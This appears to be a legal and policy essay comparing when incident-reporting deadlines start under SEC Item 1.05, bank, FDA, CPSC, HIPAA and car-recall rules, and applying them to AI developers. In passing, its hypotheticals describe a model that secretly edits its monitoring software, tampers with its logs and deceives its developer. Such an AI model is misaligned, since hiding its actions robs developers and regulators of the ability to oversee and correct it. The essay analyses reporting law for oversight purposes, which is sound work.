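A state that enforces a reasonable-belief deadline may have to argue about what a developer's evidence supported on a particular day. When the deadline instead runs from the company's own formal determination, the start date is easier to identify because the company has usually recorded that determination in minutes or an email. But the company decides when to make it. The best-documented rule of this kind is Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which the SEC adopted in 2023 for cybersecurity incidents at public companies.

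### From discovery to filing

Item 1.05 has three steps:

1. The company discovers a cybersecurity incident. No fixed number of days starts to run.
2. It determines whether the incident is material, which it must do "without unreasonable delay" after the discovery.
3. If it concludes that the incident is material, it has four business days to file a public report.

The report must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or reasonably likely material impact. The company must add any missing information in an amendment within four business days of obtaining it. River Financial Corp, for example, filed a report on June 25, 2026 and amended it three times over the next five weeks, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*. The US Attorney General can postpone a filing that would seriously endanger national security or public safety. The delay can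 last up to 120 days in extraordinary cases, and longer with the SEC's permission.

The SEC took the materiality test from Supreme Court decisions about securities fraud and shareholder votes. Information is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable investor would consider it important when making an investment decision, or if it would have noticeably changed the "total mix" of what investors knew. Some commenters wanted a numerical threshold, such as a percentage of revenue, but the SEC refused because an incident can do serious damage that is hard to quantify, for example to a company's reputation. It also expects companies to consider harm to customer relationships and the possibility of lawsuits or investigations, and to resolve doubts in favour of investors.

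Suppose a company discovers an intrusion on Monday, March 2, and a committee decides on Thursday, March 12 that it is material. The four business days are Friday, Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, so the report is due on March 18, 16 days after the discovery. If the committee finished at 15:00, a 72-hour deadline would end at 15:00 on Sunday, March 15, because a period in hours includes nights and weekends. Four business days last four to six calendar days, depending on the day of the week, and longer around a public holiday. These differences are small compared with the ten days the committee took.

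### Why the period does not start at discovery

The SEC's 2022 proposal already used the determination trigger, and most commenters who wanted a different date wanted a later one. They suggested counting from the day the company contained or repaired the damage, or disclosing the incident in the next quarterly report. Others wanted to keep the trigger but allow 15 business days or 30 days.

The SEC gave two main reasons for starting the deadline at determination. First, a company usually can't tell on the day it discovers an incident whether the incident is material, and has to gather information until it can. Second, a company that had to file before it understood an incident might alarm investors over something trivial and lead them to misprice its shares. The SEC thought that waiting until after the determination would reduce this risk. It accepted that some incidents would still look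 material at first and turn out not to be, because it expected far more mispricing if companies could wait longer to disclose material incidents.

The practical reason isn't decisive, because a company under the GDPR often can't assess the risk of a breach on the first day either, and its 72 hours are already running. The market reason is better, but it depends on the report being public. A false alarm that reaches investors can cost shareholders money within minutes, while one sent privately to a regulator takes some staff time and can be corrected in a later report. Frontier developers send their incident reports to government agencies, so the SEC's best argument for a determination trigger mostly doesn't apply to them.

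### "Without unreasonable delay"

The SEC was concerned that companies might delay the determination in order to delay the filing, so its proposal required them to make the determination "as soon as reasonably practicable after discovery of the incident". Several commenters objected that this would push companies into conclusions before they had enough information, and others objected that nobody could tell whether a company had complied. The final rule replaced "as soon as reasonably practicable" with "without unreasonable delay".

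The new wording is looser. A company that could practicably have decided on Tuesday but waited until Friday might have violated the proposal, but a three-day wait is unlikely to count as unreasonable delay under the new wording. The SEC said the change would relieve undue pressure on companies while still warning them not to stall.

It also gave examples of stalling:

- If a board committee makes the determination, the company can't intentionally put off the meeting beyond the time it normally takes to convene the members.
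- The company can't rewrite its procedures to support a later determination about an incident that is already under way. It can't extend the deadlines for assessing severity, change the criteria for reporting incidents to management, or add new steps.
- The company can't wait for complete information if it already knows enough. If intruders have reached its most valuable systems or taken large quantities of important data, it may be able to conclude that the incident is material before it knows the full extent.

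If an AI developer listed on a stock exchange knows that somebody has copied the weights of its best model, it probably doesn't need a finished forensic report to conclude that investors would care.

The first two examples compare the company with its own past conduct, so they are fairly easy to apply to a company that changes its behaviour during a crisis but don't help much against one that has always been slow. Suppose one company's committee can normally meet within two days and another's meets on the last Thursday of each month. If both take three weeks over a similar incident, the first has delayed unreasonably and the second has followed its usual practice. One commenter asked for protection for honest mistakes about timing, but the SEC thought this unnecessary because "adhering to normal internal practices" and disclosure controls would be enough to demonstrate good faith. That could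 encourage companies to adopt slow procedures before they have an incident.

Only the third example depends on what the company knows rather than on its usual procedures, so only that example could apply to the company with the monthly committee. It works best for obviously serious incidents, because in an ambiguous one the company can say it didn't know enough yet.

The restraint also applies only after discovery. A company that doesn't notice an intrusion for eight months hasn't delayed its determination, unless a court interprets "discovery" to include what the company should have found. When the incident is on a supplier's system, the SEC generally doesn't require a company to make inquiries outside its regular channels of communication with the supplier. This is considerably more lenient than the Irish regulator's treatment of Twitter.

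### Filing before a determination

In the first months of the rule, many companies filed under Item 1.05 without having concluded that their incident was material. Erik Gerding, who directed the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, argued in *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents* (2024) that these filings could lead investors to mistake a minor incident for a serious one. He encouraged companies that hadn't made a determination, or had concluded that an incident wasn't material, to use another part of the form, such as Item 8.01, which covers "other events" and has no deadline.

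If the company later determines that the incident is material, it must file under Item 1.05 within four business days of that determination. A footnote adds that filing under Item 8.01 doesn't remove the duty to make the determination without unreasonable delay. Gerding also said that if an incident is so serious that a company knows it is material before it can describe the impact, the company should file under Item 1.05, state that it hasn't determined the impact, and amend the report later. Gerding's statement is staff guidance and has no legal force.

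Filing under Item 8.01 gets news to investors early, but it also makes a delay in determining materiality harder to notice, because a company that has already disclosed the incident doesn't look secretive. The medical technology company Stryker disclosed an incident under Item 8.01 on March 11, 2026 and said it hadn't yet determined whether a material impact was reasonably likely. According to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, it never filed under Item 1.05. Stryker may well have concluded soon afterwards that the incident wasn't material, and so had nothing to file under that item. But companies don't have to announce that conclusion, so investors can't tell whether a company has reached it or is still deliberating.

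Companies sometimes file under Item 8.01 and later under Item 1.05. Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025), a law firm's review of the rule's first year, identifies three that did. Two of them had at first stated that they hadn't determined the impact, and one of these then concluded that the incident was reasonably likely to have a material effect on its results.

### How quickly companies file

Several law firms and researchers have examined the filings:

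| Source | Sample | Timing or type of filing |
|---|---|---|
| Debevoise | 26 companies that filed under Item 1.05 from December 18, 2023 to the end of 2024 | Median of 4.5 business days from detection to filing, mean of 7.88; nearly half filed within four |
| Paul Hastings, as summarised by Morrison | 75 disclosures by 48 companies, December 18, 2023 to October 31, 2024 | 32% within four days of discovery, another 46% within five to eight days |
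| Bloomberg Law | Early Item 1.05 filings | Half within four business days of the attack; one company took 32 |
| *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* | 309 filings about cybersecurity incidents, before and after the rule | 48 under Item 1.05; about two thirds of those since the rule took effect used other items |

Half of the companies in Debevoise's sample filed within about a week of detecting the incident, although the law would have let them investigate first. The Paul Hastings figures in Morrison (2025), *Form 8-K Item 1.05 Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure Trends*, suggest similar speed, with about 22% of disclosures taking more than eight days. The Paul Hastings sample is larger, probably because it includes amendments or filings under other items.

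However, the figures run from discovery to filing, so they don't measure how long companies take to make a determination, and many of the early filers hadn't made one. Of the 17 companies in Debevoise's sample that filed before Gerding's statement, only two identified a material impact in their first report, compared with five of the nine that filed afterwards. The median therefore includes many companies that filed as a precaution, and their speed isn't evidence of quick determinations.

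The samples also leave out the companies that matter most for this question, those that haven't filed. A company isn't in any count of Item 1.05 filings if it has spent four months considering whether an incident is material, or if it has wrongly concluded that the incident isn't.

Companies increasingly use the voluntary route. In 2024, Debevoise counted six companies that disclosed incidents under the voluntary Item 8.01 before Gerding's statement and 28 after it. The firm's tracker lists 29 companies under Item 1.05 and 50 under Item 8.01 in the two years after the statement, according to American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule*. *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (2026) reached a similar result by classifying filings by their content rather than their item number. Most of the voluntary filings may concern incidents that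 really were immaterial, but this is hard to know because the companies themselves made that judgement.

Hewlett Packard has the longest gap in the table, filing 32 business days (more than six weeks) after its incident. Bloomberg Law's *Companies Take Conservative Approach to New SEC Rules* suggested that if the SEC took no action, other companies might treat this as a reasonable time. That is a little unfair to Hewlett Packard, because the count starts at the incident and doesn't show when the company knew enough to judge it. But the worry about precedent is sensible, because what counts as reasonable depends largely on which cases regulators pursue.

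### Enforcement and the campaign for repeal

Debevoise reports that the SEC hadn't brought an enforcement action under the new rule by February 2025. Its staff had sent companies letters about their filings, including 14 between May and July 2024, but these mostly asked why companies had used Item 1.05 for incidents that weren't material or that they hadn't yet assessed, and what the wider impact might be. The staff was correcting companies that filed too readily. AT&T, for instance, had reported the theft of nearly all its customers' phone records under Item 1.05 while stating that it hadn't determined whether the financial impact was material.

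The SEC's settlement with Flagstar Bancorp bears more directly on late determinations. Attackers disrupted the company's online banking services in January 2021. On January 25, Flagstar stated in a Form 8-K that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer information. According to the SEC, Flagstar had learned the day before that the attackers had taken customers' names, social security numbers and account balances. It corrected the filing on February 9. Flagstar paid $3.5 million in December 2024 without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

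The SEC also found fault with how Flagstar assessed materiality. The people who decided on disclosure received regular updates, but the company's procedures didn't specify which factors to consider, who was responsible for the assessment or how to document it. This suggests a use for the SEC's existing rules on disclosure controls, the internal systems that get information to the people who decide what to publish. If a company can't produce a record of its assessment, the SEC can penalise it for the missing system without proving when it should have decided. But the settlement came almost four years after the attack, and the main charge was about a false statement rather than a late determination.

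Five banking and securities associations petitioned the SEC on May 22, 2025, to repeal Item 1.05 (DLA Piper, *The Future of the SEC's Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules*, 2025). In SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking*, they complain that companies still don't know whether to file under Item 1.05, Item 8.01 or neither, and that public disclosure conflicts with confidential reporting to regulators. They also argue that attackers can use the filings. Erez Liebermann, a Debevoise partner whose firm helped prepare a separate letter urging repeal, told American Banker that a filing strengthens a ransomware gang's negotiating position because it confirms that the theft or outage is material. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a think tank, replied that it is a stretch to call the filings a roadmap for attackers because companies don't have to publish technical details.

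In January 2026, the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, asked for comments on reforming the related rules in Regulation S-K, which governs what companies put in their regular reports. The associations asked the SEC to rescind the annual cybersecurity disclosure requirements there or, failing that, to define an incident by its impact, as bank regulators do (ABA Banking Journal (2026) summarises the letter). Commissioner Hester Peirce, who voted against the 2023 rule, is now in the majority, so repeal is a real possibility. As of early December 2026, however, the SEC has apparently not proposed changing Item 1.05. Its November 13 proposal concerns executive and director pay (Morrison Foerster, *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms*, 2026).

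### New York's financial firms and the banks

Two confidential reporting rules for the financial industry also count from a determination. The New York Department of Financial Services' cybersecurity rule requires notice within 72 hours "after determining" that an incident has occurred. The federal bank regulators' Computer-Security Incident Notification Rule requires a bank to give notice as soon as possible, and no later than 36 hours after it determines that it has had a sufficiently serious incident, which broadly means one that has materially disrupted its operations or is reasonably likely to.

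Suppose a listed bank subject to all three rules finds ransomware on its systems at 9:00 on a Monday. At 11:00 its technical staff confirm that an intruder has encrypted several servers. At 16:00 its operations managers conclude that customers will lose access to their accounts for days. On Thursday its disclosure committee concludes that the attack is material to investors.

| Rule | What the bank determines | When | Report due |
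|---|---|---|---|
| New York cybersecurity regulation | That an incident has occurred | Monday, 11:00 | Thursday, 11:00 |
| Federal bank rule | That the incident seriously disrupts its operations | Monday, 16:00 | Wednesday, 4:00 |
| SEC Item 1.05 | That the incident is material to investors | Thursday | Following Wednesday |

The bank makes three determinations about one attack, and the later ones require more judgement. Technical staff can see that someone has encrypted a server, and a manager can see that customers can't log in. Predicting what a reasonable investor would think of the lost revenue and the damage to the bank's reputation takes longer and leaves more room for argument. The delay that a determination trigger allows therefore depends heavily on what the company has to determine.

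The two confidential rules also limit delay differently from the SEC's. New York's "as promptly as possible" and the bank rule's "as soon as possible" apply to the report, and neither phrase sets its own starting point. A supervisor could argue that a firm didn't report as promptly as possible if it took three weeks to determine something obvious. The firm would answer that the duty arises only after the determination. The SEC's wording avoids this dispute because it applies to the time before the determination.

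New York and the bank regulators also have the advantage of supervising the firms continuously. Bank examiners can read incident tickets and committee minutes during an ordinary examination, so they may find a late determination that nobody reported. The RAISE Act office has no comparable examination programme.

### How much the company controls

Under a pure determination trigger, the company chooses who decides, what evidence they need and when they meet. It has a motive to delay, because bad news can lower its share price and attract lawsuits. If the trigger is awareness, discovery or reasonable belief, a regulator can argue that the period began on a date the company didn't choose, as the Dutch authority did with Booking.com.

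The company can also conclude that the incident doesn't qualify, in which case the deadline never starts. This matters more than a few weeks' delay, and a duty to decide promptly doesn't prevent it, because a committee that reaches a self-serving conclusion in two days has still complied with the timing rule.

The four business days under Item 1.05 run from the company's determination that an incident is material, not from the attack. Some commenters told the SEC that this trigger was largely outside a company's control. That is true of the attack, but the SEC's long list of prohibited delays would make little sense if companies couldn't influence the date of the determination.

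The requirement to decide "without unreasonable delay" is usually said to remove most of a company's control over when the deadline begins, and on paper it removes a fair amount. A company can't do nothing or invent new steps halfway through an incident, and it has to decide once it clearly knows enough. Courts are used to judging what is reasonable, and a company that worked continuously on its assessment has little to fear from them.

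To enforce the restraint, however, the SEC has to know when the company discovered the incident, how long it normally takes to decide and what the decision-makers knew on each day between discovery and determination. In the March example, the SEC would have to show that the committee could have reached its conclusion well before March 12. It would need the security team's tickets, the written procedures, the dates of past meetings and the updates that the committee received, all of which the company wrote and holds.

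Investors have much less. The SEC originally proposed requiring companies to disclose when they discovered an incident. One commenter objected that the date could confuse readers if the company had detected the incident long ago but only recently learned the fact that made it material. The objection was weak, since a company could have explained the gap in a sentence. The final rule requires companies to disclose only the material aspects of the incident's "timing". Many companies give the discovery date anyway, so law firms could calculate the gaps, but a company with an embarrassing gap has the most reason to be vague.

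Employees or attackers might tell the SEC about a delay. The banks' petition cites a ransomware gang that reported its own victim to the SEC to make it pay. Attackers know when they stole the data and often when they told the company, so they can be well informed about the date of discovery. But they are a poor basis for supervision, and they have no reason to report a company that pays.

The SEC can check a determination if it already has a reason to look, but almost nobody else can. The limit on delay probably has most of its effect inside companies, where lawyers can point to the list of prohibited delays when an executive wants to postpone a meeting. That effect has some value, but it is hard to measure and depends on the lawyers.

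The restraint would be harder to apply to AI developers. In the example of the model that hid its edit to the monitoring software, engineers ruled out innocent explanations by June 4 and a committee decided on June 29. If New York's determination phrase included the SEC's wording, the state would have to show that 25 days was unreasonable. It couldn't compare the delay with how long the committee usually took if the committee had never met about such an incident, and few developers have a history of deciding whether a deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

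A maximum time for making the determination would help more than a better-worded standard. The federal rule on breaches of health information requires companies to notify the people affected "without unreasonable delay and in no case later than 60 calendar days after discovery", as the SEC noted when it compared the two regimes. For AI incidents the limit could be much shorter. If a developer had at most ten days after discovery to make its determination, the committee in the example would have had to decide by June 14, and its report would have been due by June 17. Any dispute would then be about the date of discovery, but engineers' logs and messages are better evidence of that date than minutes are of when a committee could have decided. A developer that concluded an incident didn't qualify could be required to keep a dated record of its reasons, much as the GDPR requires companies to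 document the breaches they don't report.

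## Whose knowledge counts, and when not looking is no excuse

A company knows things only through people, so a deadline that depends on its knowledge needs a rule about whose knowledge counts. It also needs a rule for facts the company didn't know but could easily have found out. Older US safety laws cover both points, but the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois have no express rule on the first and at most a partial one on the second.

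### Three rules on whose knowledge counts

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes manufacturers report deaths and serious injuries that their medical devices may have caused. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) requires reports of dangerous defects in consumer products. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires hospitals, insurers and similar organisations to notify patients when someone breaches their medical data.

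| Rule | Whose knowledge counts | Facts the organisation missed | Time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, ordinary report | Any employee | Not covered by the definition of awareness | 30 calendar days |
| FDA, urgent report | Certain supervisors, and staff who handle adverse events | Not covered by the definition of awareness | 5 working days |
| CPSC | An employee able to appreciate the significance | Count if due care would have revealed them | 24 hours, after limited time for passing on and investigating |
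| HIPAA | Any member of the workforce, or an agent | Count if reasonable diligence would have revealed them | No unreasonable delay, and at most 60 calendar days |

The FDA's definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), treats a company as aware once an employee has information that "reasonably suggests" a reportable event. If a surgeon tells a sales representative on March 2 that a pump failed and injured a patient, the 30-day report is due on April 1, even if the complaints department first hears of it on March 20. A 5-day report is required for events that call for action to prevent substantial harm to public health. Recognizing such an event takes harder judgement, so the 5-day deadline starts only when the company learns of it through an employee who supervises regulatory, scientific or technical staff, or whose work involves adverse events. These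 employees can become aware through a trend analysis as well as a single case.

This distinction would suit AI incidents, because anyone at a developer can recognize that a model has injured someone, but few can judge whether a deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

Hospitals and clinics have a separate FDA deadline of 10 working days, which starts when their medical personnel learn of an event. *Medical Device Reporting in Ambulatory Care*, from the patient safety organisation ECRI, describes two starting points a facility could adopt. The 10 days could start when the manager responsible for reporting receives an internal report, or when an investigation finds that the device played a role. Both are hard to reconcile with the FDA's text, in which medical personnel include any licensed nurse or doctor and a device need only have *possibly* contributed. They show how a reporting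 organisation's own procedures can turn an awareness trigger into something like a determination trigger.

### The CPSC's time limits

The CPSC's rules are the most exact of the three. Its interpretation of the statute, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), counts information as the company's once it reaches an employee who could reasonably be expected to appreciate its significance. It then sets three limits, excluding weekends and holidays:

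1. The information should ordinarily take no more than 5 days to reach the chief executive or the person responsible for reporting.
2. If it isn't clearly reportable, the company may investigate for up to 10 days, or longer if it can show that more time is reasonable.
3. The company must report within 24 hours of having information that reasonably supports the conclusion that there is a reportable defect or danger.

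Suppose a quality engineer receives test data on Monday, March 2 suggesting that a heater can catch fire. The data should reach the responsible official by March 9, an investigation should end by March 23, and the last day to report is March 24. If the investigation establishes the danger on March 12, the report is due on March 13. If the original data clearly show the danger, the company does not need to investigate and must report by March 10 at the latest.

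A company that doesn't investigate gets no extra time. At the end of the 10 days, the CPSC treats it as having received and considered everything a diligent investigation would have produced.

The CPSC also tells companies not to wait for certainty before reporting, and it makes early reporting easier to accept by letting a company deny in the report that its product is defective. The full report must include a chronology that begins with the first information the company received, so the agency can check how long each step took. None of the three state AI laws requires such a chronology.

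### HIPAA and contractors

HIPAA goes furthest in stopping organisations from benefiting from not knowing about a breach. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* (2009), a breach is treated as discovered on the first day the organisation knows of it, or would have known "by exercising reasonable diligence". Any employee's knowledge counts, except that of the person who committed the breach. Without that exception, a hospital whose clerk stole records would be treated as discovering the theft as soon as it happened.

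An agent's knowledge also counts. Whether a contractor is an agent depends on federal common law, chiefly on how far the organisation controls the contractor's work. A billing company that handles a hospital's data has up to 60 days after it discovers a breach to tell the hospital. If the company is an independent contractor, the hospital then gets up to another 60 days, so patients may wait 120 days. If it is an agent, the hospital's period starts on the day the company discovers the breach. The Irish regulator reached a similar result for Twitter by faulting its process for learning of breaches from its processor.

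HIPAA also puts the burden of proof on the organisation, which must show that it gave every required notice or that there was no breach. Under an AI reporting law, the state would normally have to prove that the developer reported late.

### General Motors and the refusal to conclude

Under US car recall law, the reporting deadline starts when a carmaker determines that a defect is related to safety. The carmaker then has five working days to notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Read literally, the law doesn't require a carmaker to notify anyone if it never makes that determination.

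The government sued General Motors (GM) in August 1983 over its 1980 "X-cars", alleging that GM knew 1.1 million of them had brakes that locked the rear wheels too early. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *X-car brake problem only latest sign of trouble for GM*, GM had already recalled 47,000 cars and believed it had fixed the problem, but NHTSA disagreed. On December 1, federal trial judge Thomas Penfield Jackson held in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1983) that a carmaker's duty also arises when it *should* have determined that its cars had a safety defect, so it can't escape the duty by declining to reach a conclusion.

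Jackson applied constructive knowledge to a determination trigger. The statute referred to the carmaker's own good-faith decision, but he didn't let the carmaker control whether the duty arose.

GM won anyway. After a long trial, Jackson decided that the government hadn't proved its claim, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the result in *United States v. General Motors* (1988). The opinion contrasts the government's circumstantial evidence with the records of two earlier cases, which were full of broken wheels and failed steering parts. Constructive knowledge stops a company from benefiting when it ignores a defect, but the government still has to prove that the defect existed. For a deceptive model, that means proving the increase in risk.

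In a similar later dispute, over windshield wipers, NHTSA complained to GM about the "timing of defect determinations" and pointed out that the company had already spent heavily on redesigning the wiper motors, according to CNN/Money (2005). GM's general counsel, Thomas Gottschalk, who had been one of its lawyers in the 1983 case, replied that there was "legitimate doubt" that the wipers were a safety concern. GM knew the wipers had a fault and disputed only whether the fault affected safety. A developer might likewise know that its model had been deceptive and dispute only how to classify the deception.

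### The ignition switch

GM's best-known late report concerned ignition switches that could slip out of the "run" position, cutting the engine's power and sometimes preventing the airbags from inflating. GM has said it knew of a problem with certain switches as early as 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service (2014). GM notified NHTSA of a defect in 619,122 cars on February 7, 2014, and two more notices expanded the recall to 2,190,934 cars.

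GM's recall committee decided on the first recall on January 31, five working days before the first notice. If the deadline runs only from a company's determination, that notice was on time. In NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), GM still admitted that it had failed to report the defect within five working days, and it paid $35 million, the maximum penalty at the time. The order is a settlement, so it doesn't establish the date by which GM should have decided.

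Under the order, GM can't delay a committee meeting about a recall because it hasn't yet found the precise cause of a defect or worked out a remedy. It also has to tell the people who decide on recalls about safety concerns reasonably quickly. These commitments outlast the order's three-year term. For a year, GM also had to give NHTSA a monthly list of every safety issue its investigators were considering in vehicles already on the road. This let NHTSA see issues GM was still investigating, which a duty to report only conclusions would not reveal.

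NHTSA's chief counsel, O. Kevin Vincent, took the same position in a speech to industry lawyers, according to the consultancy Safety Research & Strategies. He said a manufacturer can't put off determining that a defect exists while the problem passes through several committees, or hide what it knows behind legal privilege.

### What the AI laws provide

None of the three state laws specifies whose discovery, learning or determination counts. A court would probably apply ordinary agency law, under which a company generally has notice of what its employees learn in the course of their work and ought to pass on. California's Civil Code has a provision to this effect. An engineer on the monitoring team who traces a hidden edit to the model would probably start California's 15 days, even if the engineer told no one, but a recruiter who overheard a conversation about it probably wouldn't. This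 resembles the CPSC's rule, but without the 5 days for passing the information on.

Nothing in the statute gives a named committee a role, so a developer would have a weak argument that only such a committee can "discover" an incident for the company. The argument is stronger for New York's "determination", which sounds like something the company does as a body.

New York and Illinois come close to Jackson's rule on missed facts because their reasonable-belief test is objective, though neither uses HIPAA's wording about diligence. California's law has neither the reasonable-belief test nor the diligence wording. A California judge could still read constructive knowledge into it, although a developer would point out that legislators could easily have copied HIPAA's definition of discovery. Jackson did this with the recall statute, which didn't mention constructive knowledge either, to keep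 the duty from depending on the carmaker's willingness to decide. California's cases on time limits for lawsuits would be further support.

Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, a U.S. House bill, doesn't specify whose knowledge or beliefs count either, although the Secretary of Commerce could do so in guidelines.

California's whistleblower rules may help establish what a developer knew. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that large developers must give staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents an anonymous internal channel, and must update the board every quarter on what those staff disclose and how the company responds. A warning sent through the channel therefore has a date and should reach the directors within about three months. Employees are often the only people outside management who know when the company found out,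 and the law also protects any employee who tells the authorities about an incident they have reasonable cause to believe the developer failed to report.

### An alert that nobody reads

Suppose an automated monitor flags a model's altered logs on Monday, June 1. The alert sits in a queue until June 22, when an engineer opens it and sees within an hour that the model hid its actions in a way that plainly increased catastrophic risk.

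Under the FDA's definition, no employee had acquired the information before June 22. Under HIPAA's, the date depends on how soon a careful company would have opened the alert. If a careful company would have opened it in two days, the developer counts as having discovered the incident on June 3. With a 72-hour reporting period, the report would be due on June 6 under HIPAA's definition and June 25 under the FDA's.

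Under New York and Illinois law, the deadline probably runs from the later date, because "learning facts" requires somebody to learn them. A state could argue that the monitoring team received the alert on June 1 and that the company can't rely on its staff's failure to read their messages. The CPSC's rule supports that argument, since it depends on whether an employee has *received* the information. The argument is fairly persuasive if the alert named the model and described the tampering, but less so if the alert was one of several hundred that day and noted only that the logs were shorter than usual.

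The case is harder if a second AI model sorts the alerts. Suppose that on June 1 it writes a clear note concluding that the first model has tampered with its logs, and files the note where nobody looks until June 22. If a human analyst had written the note, the developer would have known on June 1. But agency law attributes the knowledge of people to a company, and software isn't a person, so the developer could argue that it knew nothing. Accepting that argument would reward the developer for replacing an analyst with a model. A court might avoid this by treating the note as a company record that the developer had a duty to read. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016), treats information in a manufacturer's possession as "reasonably known" to it, but it applies this only to what a report must contain, not to when the deadline begins.

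Legislators could settle the point in a sentence, for example by treating a developer as knowing the contents of any high-severity alert three days after its system generated it, whether or not anyone had read it. This would give the developer a reason to label fewer alerts high-severity, so an agency would also need to check how the developer assigns severity.

### A finding by an outside evaluator or cloud provider

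An outside evaluator studying records of a model's ordinary use might find on June 1 that the model deceived its developer in a reportable way. It sends the developer a draft report on June 15, and the head of safety reads it on June 18. New York's 72 hours could end on June 4 if the evaluator's knowledge counts, on June 18 if the draft's arrival counts, or on June 21 if somebody has to read it.

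The deadline is unlikely to start on June 4. Under agency law, the evaluator's knowledge counts as the developer's only if the evaluator acted as its agent, and an evaluator that chooses its own methods and conclusions probably doesn't. The more independent the evaluator, the longer the developer can go without official knowledge of its findings. June 18 seems the best answer if the draft is clear, because the developer then has the facts. The CPSC lists information from an independent testing laboratory as something a company must evaluate, and the FDA's deadlines run from information "from any source".

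A cloud provider might notice a large, unexplained transfer from the servers that hold a model's weights. The provider is usually an independent contractor, so its suspicions don't count as the developer's until it passes them on, which none of the state laws requires it to do. The Irish regulator's reasoning about Twitter's processor doesn't easily apply here, because the AI laws have no equivalent of the relationship between a controller and its processor.

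Contracts can close most of this gap. A developer could require evaluators and cloud providers to report a suspected incident within 24 hours to someone who checks for these reports on weekends. A contract can also widen the gap, for instance by requiring an evaluator to withhold its findings until a long review ends. An evaluator that reports directly to the authorities takes a risk because, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, SB 53 doesn't protect outside evaluators from retaliation.

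### A capability nobody has tested for

If a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon but nobody has tested it for that capability, the developer has no alert or report it could have read. The capability isn't a critical safety incident under the three state laws. It would be reportable under Moran's bill, but a developer that has run no tests can truthfully say it neither knows nor reasonably believes that the capability exists.

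Jackson's ruling doesn't easily apply to an unreleased model. It concerns a carmaker that had information about its cars, or should have drawn conclusions from it. Cars on the road produce accidents and repair bills, but an unreleased model may produce no comparable information. A court could hold that a reasonable developer would have tested the model, but that would in effect use a rule about reporting deadlines to create a duty to evaluate models.

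Another weakness of the bill is that it leaves the Secretary to decide which models it covers, by "capability or other thresholds". If the Secretary uses only capability thresholds, a developer that hasn't tested its model may not know that the reporting duty applies to it. A compute threshold, such as the EU's, doesn't depend on testing.

A separate duty to evaluate works better because it doesn't depend on what the developer already knows. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. A provider that runs no tests violates that duty even if it never learns anything reportable. California requires every frontier developer to publish a summary of a new model's features and risks before deploying it, and large developers must also follow safety frameworks.

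These duties affect timing because the date of a test largely determines the date of the report. Suppose a developer finishes training a model on June 1, starts using it internally the same week and tests it for dangerous capabilities only on August 15, shortly before release. If the results are clear, a report under the bill's 7-day period would be due on August 22. If the developer had been required to test before any internal use, it would have known in early June. A developer whose only obligation is to publish before release can choose to test late.

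Large developers send California and New York periodic summaries of risk from internal use, which give the states some information about models before release. But the summaries cover only assessments the developer has done, so a developer that has done none may have little to send. The states would learn more if the summaries had to list each model in internal use, the date of its last evaluation and any question the safety team had not yet answered, much like the monthly list that NHTSA required from GM.

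A weak test can miss a capability that a determined user would bring out, leaving the developer with a document suggesting that its model is safe. A duty to test therefore needs some standard for the quality of the tests.

### The incentive not to look

If a deadline starts only when a company knows something, the company may prefer not to know. Two economics papers from 1994 are the usual starting points for this argument, although neither is about deadlines.

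In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, Jennifer Arlen considers a company that is liable for its employees' crimes. Monitoring employees deters some crimes, but it also uncovers evidence of those that still occur, which makes the company more likely to be punished. If the second effect is larger, the company monitors less, and a higher fine can reduce monitoring further.

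Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* explains how to get offenders to come forward. If the fine is $1 million and the chance of being caught is 20%, staying silent costs an offender $200,000 on average. If the authority charges slightly less than that to those who report themselves, offenders will confess, and the authority will save money on investigations and deter offences almost as well as before. This assumes that offenders know what they did. A developer that hasn't searched its logs has nothing to confess, so leniency towards known incidents helps only if it also makes searching more attractive.

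A simple calculation combines the two ideas. Suppose the probability that a developer's logs contain an unnoticed incident is *q*, and a search that would find it costs *c*. Reporting the incident costs the developer *R*, in legal fees, lost customers and lawsuits, but finding it early saves *B*. If the developer doesn't search, there is a probability *p* that somebody else exposes the incident. The developer then bears *R* anyway, plus a penalty *F* if the law doesn't excuse its ignorance. Searching is cheaper when

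c < q × [B + pF − (1 − p)R]

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a developer has had an incident. A search costs $100,000 and would reveal any incident. Reporting it would cost $5 million, but finding it would save $2 million. Without a search, an incident has a 20% chance of coming to light anyway, and the developer would then bear the same $5 million cost. If there is no penalty for ignorance, searching costs $400,000 on average and not searching costs $100,000, so the developer has a reason not to look.

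A constructive-knowledge rule adds the penalty *F* to the cost of not searching, but at California's maximum of $1 million it adds only $20,000. The penalty would have to exceed $15 million to change the developer's choice in this example. If the chance of exposure were 80% instead of 20%, the two options would cost the same without the penalty, and even a small one would make searching the cheaper option. Whistleblowers, outside evaluators and inspections may therefore do more than the wording of the trigger to make a developer search.

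Lowering the cost of reporting also encourages developers to search for incidents. If reporting cost $1 million instead of $5 million, searching would pay for itself even with no penalty. Confidential reporting lowers the cost, and so does the CPSC's policy of letting companies report while denying the defect. Moran's bill would go further by barring the use of a report as evidence against the developer in a lawsuit or enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. The exception is necessary, but because of it, a developer that finds an old incident after missing the deadline still has a reason to keep quiet.

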